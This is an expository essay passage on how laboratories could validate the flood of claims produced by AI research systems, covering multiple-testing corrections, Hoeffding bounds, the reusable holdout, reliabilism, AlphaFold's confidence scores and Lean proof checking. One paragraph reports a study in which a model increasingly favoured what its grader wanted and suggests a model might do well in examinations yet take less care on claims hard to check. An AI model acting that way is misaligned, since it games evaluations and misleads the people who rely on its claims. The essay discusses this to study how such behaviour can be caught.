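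Of the two bodies of data, only the mixing experiments can test the hypothesis independently, because the 2023 findings went into it. The experiments would support it equally well whoever had proposed it. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, write that the system proposed the mechanism "independently". That is fair if it means independently of the unpublished experiments, but too strong if it suggests independence from the team's earlier work. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) reports a similar objection from the chemist Derek Lowe, that one of Co-Scientist's ideas for treating leukaemia was not new.

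When only part of a hypothesis is new, it is probably better to check the novelty of each claim than of the whole. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026) presents a method that does this for research proposals. When the researchers inserted an already published contribution into 100 proposals, their method still kept 91 of them as partly new, while the best existing check kept 76. The method is useful for identifying old claims, but a claim can be new even if all the data supporting it were used to produce it.

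### Many claims tested on the same data

Co-Scientist gave five answers to Penadés's question. If the third had matched, people would probably still have been impressed, so a fair assessment has to allow for several chances of success. This matters much more when a system makes thousands of claims. If 20 false claims each have an independent 5% chance of passing a test, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

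The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the permitted error by the number of claims. To keep the chance of accepting even one false claim below 5% across 10,000 claims, a laboratory would accept a claim only if its p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if the effect did not exist, was at most 0.05/10,000, or 0.000005. The correction works even if the tests are correlated. To detect a real effect 80% of the time, a standard test would need a sample only about 3.7 times as large as it would for a single claim.

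Often a few false claims are tolerable as long as most of the accepted ones are true. Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg showed in 1995 how to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false claims among those accepted. Their method ranks the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

*p*<sub>(*i*)</sub> ≤ *q* × *i* / *m*

where *q* is the permitted rate. It then accepts that claim and all those ranked before it. Suppose that *m* is 10,000, *q* is 5%, and the last p-value to satisfy the condition is the 400th, which must be 0.002 or less. The laboratory accepts 400 claims, and can expect about 20 of them at most to be false. The guarantee holds for independent tests and some kinds of correlation. To cover every kind, the laboratory would have to divide the thresholds by about 9.8.

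Both methods need an accurate count of the tests, including unreported ones. If an agent tests 10,000 claims and reports only the best five, the count is 10,000. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken added that a researcher who runs only one test can still have a multiple-testing problem if she would have chosen a different test had the data looked different.

### A million claims and 3,501 records

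An inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 shows how far one dataset can go. Suppose that every claim concerns a proportion, such as "30% of patients with this diagnosis relapse within a year", and that the records are a random sample of the patients in question. If someone fixed the claim before looking at the records, the probability that the proportion among *n* records differs from the true one by ε or more is at most

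2*e*<sup>−2*n*ε²</sup>

For *k* claims, the probability that any of the proportions is that far off is at most *k* times as large. Setting this to 5% and ε to 0.05 gives the number of records needed to estimate all *k* proportions within 0.05, with 95% confidence:

*n* = ln(2*k*/0.05) / 0.005

| Claims fixed in advance | Records needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 738 |
| 100 | 1,659 |
| 10,000 | 2,580 |
| 1,000,000 | 3,501 |
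| 1,000,000,000 | 4,883 |

A million claims need fewer than five times as many records as one claim, so the premise that each test settles about one claim is badly wrong for claims like these. A system that makes 10,000 claims a year would need 2,580 records in its first year, and 2,902 would cover all 50,000 claims from its first five years. Even if production doubled every year, each additional year would require only about 140 more records. Because the data needed would grow only linearly as the number of claims grew exponentially, validation would not have to fall behind.

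Hoeffding's formula, however, applies only to proportions and other averages of quantities with known limits, and it requires a random sample, which hospital records seldom provide. Only records relevant to the claim count, so a claim about women over 80 needs enough records of women over 80. A margin of 0.05 is also useless for a side effect that affects one patient in a thousand. Estimating a single proportion within 0.0005 takes 7.4 million records under Hoeffding's formula, although sharper inequalities for rare events require far fewer.

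### When earlier answers shape the next claim

The easiest condition to violate is that the claims were fixed in advance. Most people and most agents explore data through adaptive testing, in which earlier answers help determine the next claim.

Suppose an agent has the records of 1,000 patients, half of whom relapsed. Each record also lists 1,001 yes-or-no features that have nothing to do with relapse and are as random as coin tosses. The agent counts how often each feature agrees with relapse. By luck, some agree slightly more than half the time and others slightly less. The agent reverses the ones that agree less than half the time, then predicts relapse by a majority vote of all 1,001. The vote will be right about 79% of the time on these 1,000 records but only half the time on new patients.

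If the agent had fixed all 1,002 claims in advance, Hoeffding's inequality would have guaranteed with 95% confidence that every error was below 0.073. The vote is off by 0.29 because the agent built it from the earlier answers in a way that makes about a thousand small chance errors add up. The agent could have built any of 2<sup>1001</sup> different votes, one for each pattern of reversals. Using that number as *k* in the formula gives a valid guarantee, but estimating the vote's accuracy within 0.05 then takes about 139,500 records. The data needed now grow in proportion to the number of questions rather than its logarithm.

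Cynthia Dwork and colleagues found a way to do better, which they published in *Science* in 2015 as the "reusable holdout". It works like this:

1. Someone divides the records at random into a training set and a holdout. The analyst, who may be a person or a program, can study the training set freely but never sees the holdout.
2. The analyst submits a claim, for instance that a certain rule predicts relapse 79% of the time.
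3. An algorithm called Thresholdout works out the figure on both sets and checks whether the difference exceeds a threshold, to which it has added a little random noise.
4. If the difference is small, the algorithm returns the figure from the training set. The analyst already had that figure, so she learns only that the holdout roughly agrees.
5. If the difference is large, she has probably overfitted the training set. The algorithm returns the holdout's figure with some random noise added, and takes one unit from a fixed budget.
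6. When the budget runs out, the algorithm stops answering and the analyst needs new data.

In the example, the rule would score 79% on the training set and about 50% on the holdout, so the analyst would use one unit to learn that the rule is worthless. The idea of adding noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about a group while revealing very little about any member. Dwork and colleagues proved that it also prevents overfitting, because an analyst who learns very little about individual records cannot fit her claims to their quirks. In a simulation with meaningless data, repeated use of an ordinary holdout made a worthless rule appear more than 60% accurate, while Thresholdout correctly estimated its accuracy at about 50%. The number of claims an analyst can check this way may grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as few of them overfit.

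Moritz Hardt and Jonathan Ullman proved in 2014 that, against the worst possible analyst, no efficient algorithm can give accurate answers to more than about *n*³ adaptive questions from *n* records. In 2015 Thomas Steinke and Ullman lowered this limit to about *n*², which is roughly what the best efficient methods achieve. The number of questions also depends on the precision required. To answer within ε, these methods can handle on the order of *n*²ε⁴ questions, leaving out constants and logarithms. With 3,501 records and a margin of 0.05, that is about 77 questions, compared with a million if the questions are fixed in advance. With a million records and the same margin, it is about 6 million adaptive questions.

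The proofs of these limits assume that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, as nearly all modern cryptography does. They also assume that each record has many features and that the analyst, unlike the algorithm, knows the population and picks questions to make the algorithm fail. With unlimited computing time, an algorithm could answer far more questions, unless the number of features is very large.

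Real analysts are rarely so hostile. In 2019 Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues examined more than a hundred machine-learning competitions in which entrants had repeatedly checked their work against the same test data, and found little sign of serious overfitting. But these entrants were people, who submit a limited number of entries and mostly try ideas they have some reason to believe in. An agent that tries thousands of variations and keeps whatever raises its score may behave more like the analyst in the proofs.

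### Agents that search one dataset

Some agents test adaptively by design. Google DeepMind describes AlphaEvolve as generating many candidate algorithms, keeping those that score highest and using them to produce the next generation. If the score measures exactly what people want, such as a program's running time, there is nothing to overfit. But if it measures agreement with a fixed set of observations, each generation fits the chance patterns in those observations more closely.

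*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) makes a similar distinction between writing software and analysing data. A coding agent can run its program, and each failed run rules out some wrong programs, but an agent with a fixed dataset cannot run the experiment that would rule out a wrong hypothesis. In a simple demonstration, the researchers easily generated plausible but contradictory hypotheses from one dataset. A significant result on that dataset therefore did not verify any of them.

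*An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) uses the simplest defence. An agent repeatedly revises a script for combining economic forecasts and sees each version's score on one part of the data. A researcher scores the chosen script on the other part, the holdout, only after the search has ended. The paper calls this a practical guardrail rather than a full cure because, as with the hydrologists' second set of measurements, a holdout that people keep consulting becomes part of the search. One dataset can therefore support a very long search but only a few final tests, unless someone adds protections such as Thresholdout.

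Another defence is to limit how complicated the final claim may be. Suppose that an agent must state its prediction rule in 20 tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000. It could then state at most 100,000²⁰ different rules. By Hoeffding's formula, about 46,800 records are enough to estimate the accuracy of all of them within 0.05, however the agent searched and however often it looked at the data. The title of *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), a paper on machine-learning research agents, sums up the idea. The method works only if the rule's meaning does not depend on the data. "Use the features that did best in these records" is short, but it can stand for a different rule in each dataset.

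### Claims that more records would not settle

All of these guarantees concern the gap between a sample and the population it came from. They do not help when, as in the earlier example of hospital records, doctors may have given a drug to healthier patients. Suppose that half of all patients take the drug, and that scarring gets worse in 20% of those who take it and 40% of those who don't. These percentages fit a drug that halves the risk just as well as a drug that does nothing but was given to healthier patients, whether there are a thousand records or a billion. If everyone took the drug, scarring would get worse in 20% of patients under the first explanation and 30% under the second.

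Old data can sometimes be used to decide between such explanations, if the archive contains a randomised trial or if chance determined who got the drug, for example because a hospital ran out of it for a month. But if nobody has given a compound to a patient, no archive contains data on what it does to patients. An analyst can extrapolate from similar compounds, but the result is only as reliable as the assumption that they are similar in the respects that matter.

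New conditions cause the same difficulty even for claims that aren't about causes. Google Flu Trends, which estimated the spread of flu from Google searches, had closely matched several years of official figures. In 2009 it missed the first wave of a flu pandemic, which arrived outside the usual season. More records of ordinary winters would have made its estimates for ordinary winters more precise, but would not have tested it on an outbreak at another time of year.

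Rival claims can also fit all the existing data. When Alqurainy and colleagues found related islands in distantly related bacteria, they saw two possible explanations: the islands move easily between species, or they are very old and have diversified within separate groups of bacteria. With more genomes, Penadés's team later found nearly identical copies of one island in seven species, which is hard to explain if the copies had been evolving separately since ancient times. But the genomes did not show how the islands had travelled. Co-Scientist had also suggested conjugation, the direct transfer of DNA between bacteria, and an island that arrived that way could look the same in the genome as one that arrived in a capsid with a borrowed tail. To test whether borrowed tails work, He and colleagues had to mix capsids and tails in the laboratory. Their success does not rule out conjugation as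 a second route, and Penadés said in the interview that his laboratory had started work on that too.

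## Certifying the source instead of each claim

People test a thermometer to find the range over which it works, then trust its readings without checking each one. If laboratories could certify a source of scientific claims in the same way, they could accept most of its claims untested. The philosophical basis for this is reliabilism, the view that a belief's justification depends on the reliability of its source. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) quotes a comparison by Alvin Goldman, the American philosopher who developed the view. A good cup of espresso from a reliable machine may be no better than a good cup from an unreliable one, but the reliable machine is more likely to make the next cup good too. Similarly, if a fast source of claims is reliable, the claims that nobody has time to test are more likely to be true.

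### Processes that nobody can follow

One reason to test a source from the outside is that people often cannot follow what happens inside it. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process "epistemically opaque" to a person if she does not know everything about it that bears on whether to believe its result. It is "essentially" opaque if, given her nature, she could not know all of this. Most computer simulations are essentially opaque to human beings, because they involve more calculations than any person or team could work through. Florian Boge and Paul Grünke added a further level for processes opaque to anyone at all.

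Durán and Formanek distinguish two obstacles. A person may have no access to the steps, for instance because the computer discards them, or she may have access but be unable to check them all in the time she has. If believing a result required checking every step, nobody would be justified in believing a weather forecast. They reply with "computational reliabilism", on which researchers are justified in believing the results of a simulation if it yields trustworthy results most of the time. They list four kinds of grounds for thinking that it does:

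- **Verification and validation.** Programmers check that the software solves its equations correctly, and scientists compare its results with measurements.
- **Robustness.** Researchers build models with different structures and see whether they agree. One team compared a simulation of individual Italians during an epidemic with a model that divided the population into cells on a map.
- **Track record.** Methods that have worked tend to stay in use, and programmers learn to avoid those that have failed.
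- **Expert knowledge.** This is the weakest of the four, because it can be idiosyncratic.

Goldman's version requires the process to be reliable but does not require anyone to know that it is. Durán and Formanek do require reasons for trusting the methods that certify a simulation, and those reasons may depend on further methods. For example, a simulation that needs random numbers is only as good as the program that generates them. Durán and Formanek admit they cannot say where this chain of methods ends. When a simulation is about the physical world, at least part of the chain has to end in observations, so certifying a source reduces the testing needed but does not replace it.

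Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning and warns against equating accuracy with reliability. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 identity photographs and reported that it could distinguish criminals from other people with roughly 95% accuracy. When they shuffled the labels and retrained it, accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that the network had found a real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán objects that nobody is justified in calling a person a criminal because of facial features, since criminality depends on laws and social conditions. He would also ask whether the network's categories fit what scientists already know, and whether its results have survived replication and debate. The biologist Carl Bergstrom and the data scientist Jevin West pointed out that the non-criminals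 in the published examples seemed to be smiling slightly, so the network may have learned to detect smiles, a mistake that testing on more photographs from the same collections would not have exposed.

### Relying on experts

Scientists already believe many things they have not checked. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) discusses a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work alone. He argues that depending on experts is often more rational than thinking for oneself, because a person who insisted on checking everything would end up with crude and poorly tested beliefs. Hardwig thought that a layperson who relies on an expert has no evidence for the claim itself. *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* replies that a good reason to believe that an expert has good reasons is a kind of evidence.

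Hardwig's condition on this dependence is that when one person believes a claim because a second does, and the second because a third does, someone at the end of the chain must have the evidence. With an opaque model, there may be no such person. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, sees this as a new problem. On the usual account, scientists who depend on work they cannot check must trust whoever did it, and can trust only people who can be held accountable. But no one can be held accountable for everything a neural network has learned in training.

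Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, denies that there is a new problem of principle. His counterexample is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Biologists rely on it although its workings are opaque. Ortmann thinks they are entitled to if trustworthy researchers have shown by adequate tests that it is reliable in the context where they use it. Hardwig's chain then ends with the people who ran those tests, who have evidence about the source but not about each claim.

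Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that relying on such models differs from relying on instruments or experts. A Geiger counter works because radiation physically causes a charge inside it. Galileo could trust his telescope without understanding refraction because a stable physical process linked the image to the sky. An expert can give reasons that other experts can examine. A neural network is a mathematical function that nobody designed in detail, and its output doesn't come with reasons that experts can examine in the same way.

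Duede thinks a good test record does not fill this gap. Training can produce many networks that do equally well on the test data but behave differently in use, and rare cases can be too varied for any test set to cover. He still thinks scientists can be justified in relying on these models, partly by running experiments on the models themselves.

Duede also points out that opacity matters less when a model only helps people discover something. In 2021 mathematicians working with DeepMind trained a network to predict one property of a knot from several others. It was right about 78% of the time, which persuaded them to look for a formula connecting the properties. Their first conjecture was false, but they corrected it and proved the new version. The proof would be just as valid if the network had been unreliable. This reasoning doesn't apply to the thousands of claims that people would like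 to accept because they trust the source, without checking each one.

Ortmann and Duede disagree less than they seem to. Ortmann asks for reliability in a given context, and Duede worries that nobody knows where that context ends. The limits of human expertise can be unclear too, as when a good heart surgeon gives bad advice about diet. Ortmann is therefore probably right that the problem is not new in principle, but it is harder in practice with a neural network because people have much more experience of how surgeons go wrong.

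### A sample of 300 claims

Suppose that a laboratory draws 300 claims at random from a system's output, tests them, and finds no false ones. If 1% of all the system's claims were false, a sample of this size would contain no false claim only 4.9% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). The laboratory can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. For *n* claims that all pass, the highest plausible error rate *p* comes from

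(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

which gives roughly *p* = 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

The total number of claims does not appear in the formula. Each random draw has about a 1% chance of finding a false claim whether 100 of 10,000 claims are false or 10,000 of a million. A sample of 300 would miss every false claim 4.7% of the time in the first case and 4.9% in the second.

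The laboratories in the earlier example could run 500 tests a year, enough for this sample even if the system made a million claims a year. If the relevant community accepts claims from any source with an error rate below 1%, 300 tests are enough to validate all 10,000 claims. This defeats the lag argument's sixth premise, that only a test can validate a claim.

Up to about 100 of those claims may still be false, and the sample gives no hint which. Someone who needs a single claim may not mind. But if a project depends on 50 claims, each with an independent 1% chance of being false, the probability that all 50 are true is only 61%. A larger sample lowers the limit:

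| Random tests, all passed | Error rate below | Possible errors in 10,000 claims | Possible errors in 1,000,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 1,000 |

The sample can stay the same size as production grows only if people care about the *share* of claims that are false. If they can tolerate only a fixed number of errors, perhaps because each could harm patients, testing has to grow with production. Showing that a million claims contain at most 100 errors would take about 30,000 tests without a failure, or 60 years' work for these laboratories.

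The source also has to be very good. A system with Kosmos's record on interpretations would almost certainly fail within the first dozen tests. Sampling its claims would still give a useful base rate, but wouldn't justify accepting the rest untested. A developer who keeps submitting new versions will eventually have one pass by luck, just as one of many false claims will eventually pass a test.

### Claims unlike the ones in the sample

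Laboratories prefer claims that are quick to test, and these may not be typical. Suppose that laboratories can use cells to test 8,000 of the 10,000 claims within weeks, while the other 2,000 require years of work with patients. If all 300 tests come from the first group, they provide no information about the second. Half of the 2,000 could be false, which would mean 1,000 errors instead of 100. A random sample would include about 60 of the slow claims, and laboratories would have to wait years for those results before certifying anything.

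Taking a separate sample of 300 from each kind of claim would help, but 20 kinds would require 6,000 tests. The amount of testing therefore depends on the number of kinds, and somebody has to decide what counts as a kind. Philosophers call a version of this difficulty the generality problem for reliabilism. The same prediction can be described as coming from AlphaFold, from AlphaFold applied to human proteins, or from AlphaFold applied to human proteins that change shape. These processes may have very different error rates, and reliabilism does not specify which process matters.

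The tests also have to be accurate. If a test catches only half of the false claims, 300 passes put an upper limit of about 2% on the error rate. If it never catches a certain kind of error, as the light-based test never caught the glowing compounds, the passes put no limit on errors of that kind. Tests can also reject true claims. The test used in the earlier calculations passes 80% of true claims and 5% of false ones, so about 60 of 300 true claims would fail. If 237 of the 300 passed, the laboratory would estimate that about 98.7% of the claims are true, but with a sample this small the real figure could be as low as 92%.

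A source also cannot certify itself. The philosopher Jonathan Vogel imagined a driver who looks at her fuel gauge, believes the tank is as full as the gauge indicates, and counts this as a success for the gauge. After doing this many times, she concludes that the gauge is never wrong. A laboratory that lets one language model judge the claims of a similar model faces a milder version of this problem, because the two models may make the same mistakes.

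A certificate also applies only to the source the laboratory tested. Developers replace their models every few months and change the tools and instructions around them even more often. If some claims in the sample need a four-year trial, the version that produced them will be obsolete before the results arrive.

Even an unchanged source can become less reliable when people use it for something new. Durán gives the example of Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. It had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched what local doctors thought best. Agreement with local doctors is an imperfect measure of accuracy, but the weaker results abroad suggest the system was reliable only locally, at best.

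A random sample can miss errors that are concentrated in one rare kind of claim. Suppose a source is always wrong about one rare type of protein, which accounts for one in a thousand of its claims. A random sample of 300 claims would include none about that protein type 74% of the time. If a fifth of researchers' new questions are later about these proteins, the error rate on new questions will be at least 20%, although the source has not changed. *From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025) adds that people are least likely to notice errors where they know least. Anyone can spot a sixth finger in a generated picture of a hand, but nobody has that kind of background knowledge at the frontier of a science.

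A language model may also behave differently when it expects someone to grade its work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) found that, as training went on, versions of one model increasingly favoured what they believed their grader wanted over what they believed users or developers wanted. Such a model could do well in a special examination and worse in ordinary use. Laboratories can reduce this risk by testing a sample of claims the model has already made in ordinary use, without having told it which ones they would test. This does not help if the model can recognise in advance which kinds of claims are easy to check and takes less care over the others.

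### AlphaFold's confidence scores

AlphaFold is probably the best example of a source that scientists trust without testing each claim. Experimenters have determined the structures of a few hundred thousand proteins, often after months or years of work on a single one. AlphaFold's public database holds predictions for more than 200 million. The main weakness of the sample of 300 is that nobody knows where the errors are, and AlphaFold could remedy this because it also grades each prediction.

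The main grade is the pLDDT, a score from 0 to 100 for each amino acid, the unit from which proteins are built. It forecasts how well that part of the prediction would match an experimental structure. The match is measured by comparing the amino acid's distances to its neighbours in the two structures and finding what share of them agree within each of four margins, from 0.5 to 4 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). The pLDDT is a forecast of the average of these four shares, so a score of 90 means about 90% local agreement is expected, not that the structure has a 90% probability of being right. Because the score covers only the immediate surroundings, two parts of a protein can each score above 90 even though AlphaFold has placed them wrongly relative to each other. A separate score, the predicted aligned error, estimates mistakes of that sort.

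Scores like these are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning that the forecasts match the results on average. DeepMind's researchers reported in 2021 that the forecasts were about right on average for 10,795 protein chains whose structures were not in the training data, and that forecast and actual agreement had a correlation of 0.76. In human proteins, 36% of amino acids scored above 90 and another 22% scored between 70 and 90. Many of the low scores belong to stretches that have no fixed shape, so a low score can help identify such stretches.

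Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues made a more demanding comparison in a 2023 *Nature Methods* paper. They tested AlphaFold's predictions directly against measurements, because the structures in public databases are themselves interpretations of measurements. They used 102 maps of electron density, which crystallographers obtain by scattering X-rays from protein crystals, and prepared the maps without using the predictions or the published structures. Many predictions fitted the maps remarkably well, but the average correlation was 0.56 for the predictions and 0.86 for the published structures. Even in the parts AlphaFold predicted with the highest confidence, typical errors were about twice as large as those in experimental structures, and about 10% of these parts had errors big enough to mislead someone designing a drug.

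Some of this gap is not prediction error, because a protein can take slightly different shapes in different crystals. When Terwilliger and colleagues compared pairs of experimental structures of the same protein in different crystals, the typical difference was 0.6 ångströms, against 1.0 between a prediction and an experiment. AlphaFold 2 also does not account for the other molecules a protein binds. The team recommended treating the predictions as very useful hypotheses and confirming the details by experiment, especially where other molecules are involved.

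Later work has found kinds of proteins for which the confidence scores are a poor guide. Some proteins, for example, switch between two different folds. In 2024 Devlina Chakravarty, Lauren Porter and colleagues generated more than 280,000 predictions for known fold-switchers with several versions of AlphaFold. They found both folds for only 35% of the proteins that had probably been in the training data. AlphaFold captured one of seven fold-switchers outside the training data. AlphaFold 2's confidence scores, which had been calibrated on ordinary proteins, tended to favour predictions that did not match the second fold.

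AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins bind other molecules. Its developers reported that it sometimes predicts structure in regions that have none, but usually gives these regions very low confidence, which warns careful users. But in a test published in 2025, Matthew Masters and colleagues altered the amino acids around a binding site so that the molecule should no longer have bound there. AlphaFold 3 and similar programs often still put it in the same place, which suggests that their predictions relied partly on similar complexes in their training data instead of on what would hold the molecule there.

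The proteins with known structures are not a random sample of all proteins, because some are much easier to crystallise and biologists have studied some far more than others, so no test on known structures can fully certify the 200 million predictions. Ortmann's example still holds for the overall shape of an ordinary protein, where the evidence of reliability is very strong. The evidence is much weaker for the exact shape of a binding site, and weaker still for proteins that change their fold.

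### Reliability or explanation

If AlphaFold's record is good enough, it may not matter that nobody can explain its individual predictions. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) presents the question as a choice among three claims that cannot all be true:

- AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge.
- Predictions alone are not scientific knowledge unless people can derive them from established scientific principles.
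- Scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque.

The paper keeps the first two and gives up the third, on the grounds that scientific knowledge can belong to a community without every part being clear to an individual. A reliabilist could more easily give up the second instead, since a reliable process can justify a belief that nobody can derive from principles.

Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, point out that doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully understanding how it works, and that they still use lithium this way. Both treatments show that a drug can be reliable without being fully explained, but doctors had observed their effects in patients, rather than accepting an untested drug because its source had been right about others.

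Explanations also have a poor record as a substitute for tests. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) criticise the common practice of explaining an opaque model with a second, simpler one. A simpler model that behaved exactly like the original could replace it, and one that doesn't may give a wrong explanation of what the original did. A clear but mistaken explanation can make people more willing to accept a false result. Afroogh and colleagues would rather have experts certify a system by comparing its predictions with established knowledge and real outcomes.

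Their proposal works best where experts can make such comparisons, while the lag argument concerns claims that nobody has compared with anything. Even a partial explanation can help with those claims, because it may indicate which of them resemble the tested ones. AlphaFold 2 relies heavily on comparing a protein's sequence with those of its evolutionary relatives, so biologists who know this have a reason to be cautious about proteins with few known relatives. DeepMind did find that accuracy dropped sharply when there were fewer than about 30 related sequences. A laboratory can use this sort of explanation to choose its next sample, though it does not show that any particular prediction is right. Heidari and Mohseni, who also value understanding for its own sake, similarly argue that when a system outperforms human scientists, its high accuracy so far does not guarantee accuracy in new domains,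 and that people need some understanding of their own to check this independently.

Certifying a source does not settle how much weight its users should give to other evidence. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) argues that the output of a sufficiently reliable system should count as one reason among others, rather than replace a person's own reasons altogether. Suppose a source that is right 99% of the time claims that a compound is harmless. A chemist then gets an independent result that is 50 times as likely if the compound is harmful as if it is harmless. The odds that it is harmless fall from 99:1 to about 2:1, a probability of 66%. If she let the source replace her own reasons, she would still be 99% confident and might give the compound to patients.

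## Proof and indirect support in place of tests

Certifying a source still takes hundreds of tests, and laboratories have to repeat them whenever the source changes. Mathematicians don't need tests because they can prove their claims, and many physicists have had confidence in string theory for decades although no experiment has confirmed it. If other fields could rely on proof or indirect support in the same way, a shortage of tests would matter much less.

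### How a computer checks a proof

In Lean, a formal language for mathematics, each statement is a type, which describes what a piece of code produces, such as a whole number or a list of names. A proof of the statement is a program of that type. For example, a proof of "if A, then B" is a program that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A small part of Lean called the kernel checks every step of the program against a short list of rules and confirms that the result has the right type. If the proof passes, the theorem is equally secure whether the proof came from a famous mathematician or from a language model that is usually wrong, so nobody has to certify the model.

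Checking an answer can take far less work than finding it because the checker does not have to search. Someone looking for a factor of 1,022,117 by trying the prime numbers in order needs 169 divisions. Checking that the number equals 1,009 × 1,013 takes one multiplication. The difference is much greater for proofs. If a proof has 50 steps, with ten plausible moves at each, there are 10<sup>50</sup> possible sequences to search blindly, while the checker follows only one.

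In 1991 Christopher Sogge proposed the local smoothing conjecture, roughly that waves can focus very sharply only for brief moments. It implies the Kakeya conjecture, about how little space a needle needs to point in every direction. After Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl proved the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions, Quanta Magazine's *‘Once in a Century’ Proof Settles Math’s Kakeya Conjecture* (2025) took its title from a colleague's comment quoted in the article. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a proof of local smoothing in every dimension, which also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. The company's model found the proof on 18 October 2026, and a Lean version was ready the next day.

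Human referees are much slower. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* reports that referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* spent years on Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, and could not certify all of it. Hales decided to have a computer check the proof, and he and his colleagues took until 2014 to finish translating it for the computer.

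In mathematics, then, a claim needs no test, and computers can check proofs about as fast as other computers write them. Earlier that October, OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts after asking one model to try about 4,000 problems. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that each solution took an average of three hours of computing, and that none of the three manuscripts OpenAI later withdrew had a Lean proof. People still have to check results that have no Lean version. OpenAI has withheld a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

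The kernel can contain mistakes. The release notes for Lean (2026) describe a bug, since fixed, that let a specially written program get any statement accepted, even a false one. But programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out, a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. Checking a proof with more than one version is important for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced in November 2026, because at about 17 million lines it is far too long for anyone to check by reading.

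### From the formal statement to the world

Lean checks the proof of a formal statement, but people have to check that the statement says what they meant. Lean's natural numbers include no negatives, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and a formula copied from a textbook may no longer mean the same thing. If a faulty definition makes a theorem's assumptions contradict one another, any conclusion follows from them, and Lean will accept a proof of it. Checking the statements takes much less reading than checking the proofs. For one set of AI results, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) notes that a reader has to examine twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages.

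Even when the main statement is right, the formal proof may differ from the written one. In September 2026 OpenAI published, both as a paper and in Lean, a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the two versions contain different arguments. For example, one intermediate result in the paper controls a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest result in Lean needs five and is therefore weaker.

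Bastounis and colleagues show how this can happen with a simpler example. They gave a chatbot a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead of (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Asked to write this argument in Lean, the chatbot corrected the factors and returned a valid proof. Anyone who took the Lean code as support for the original argument would have been misled. Bastounis and colleagues do not say that OpenAI's paper is wrong, and they accept that its Lean code establishes the theorem. Readers who only want to know whether the theorem is true can therefore ignore the mismatch, but it matters to anyone who wants to reuse the paper's intermediate results.

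They also argue that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem (deciding whether any given program will ever stop), which no algorithm can solve. This limits what a program could do for all possible texts, but a mathematician can still compare one lemma with one piece of code.

A correct theorem about a model also leaves open whether the model fits the world. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) states that the equations can develop a singularity in finite time, meaning that the fluid's speed becomes infinite at some points. Scientific American notes that this is impossible in nature. The theorem therefore identifies circumstances in which the equations fail to describe a real fluid. Finding out how well they describe water in a pipe still requires measuring the water.

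Proofs also inherit the uncertainty of their premises. One of OpenAI's October results was that the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption that certain computing problems have no fast solution, is false. Hundreds of papers had relied on it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. Their conclusions may still follow from the hypothesis, but that is no longer a reason to believe them. Lean could have checked every derivation without exposing the false premise. Similarly, a proof about what a compound does in the liver is only as reliable as the measurements it relies on.

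### Questioning a stronger prover

A judge can sometimes check a claim by asking questions, without seeing a full proof. Suppose a colour-blind judge holds two balls that look identical to him, and someone claims that one is red and the other green. The judge hides the balls behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether he did. Someone who can see the difference will always answer correctly. If the judge repeats the test 20 times, a bluffer has about a one-in-a-million chance (1/2²⁰) of getting every answer right.

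Computer scientists call this an interactive proof. Adi Shamir, building on several others' work, proved in 1990 that a judge with modest computing power can use such questioning to check any answer a computer could work out with modest memory, even if the computation took an extremely long time.

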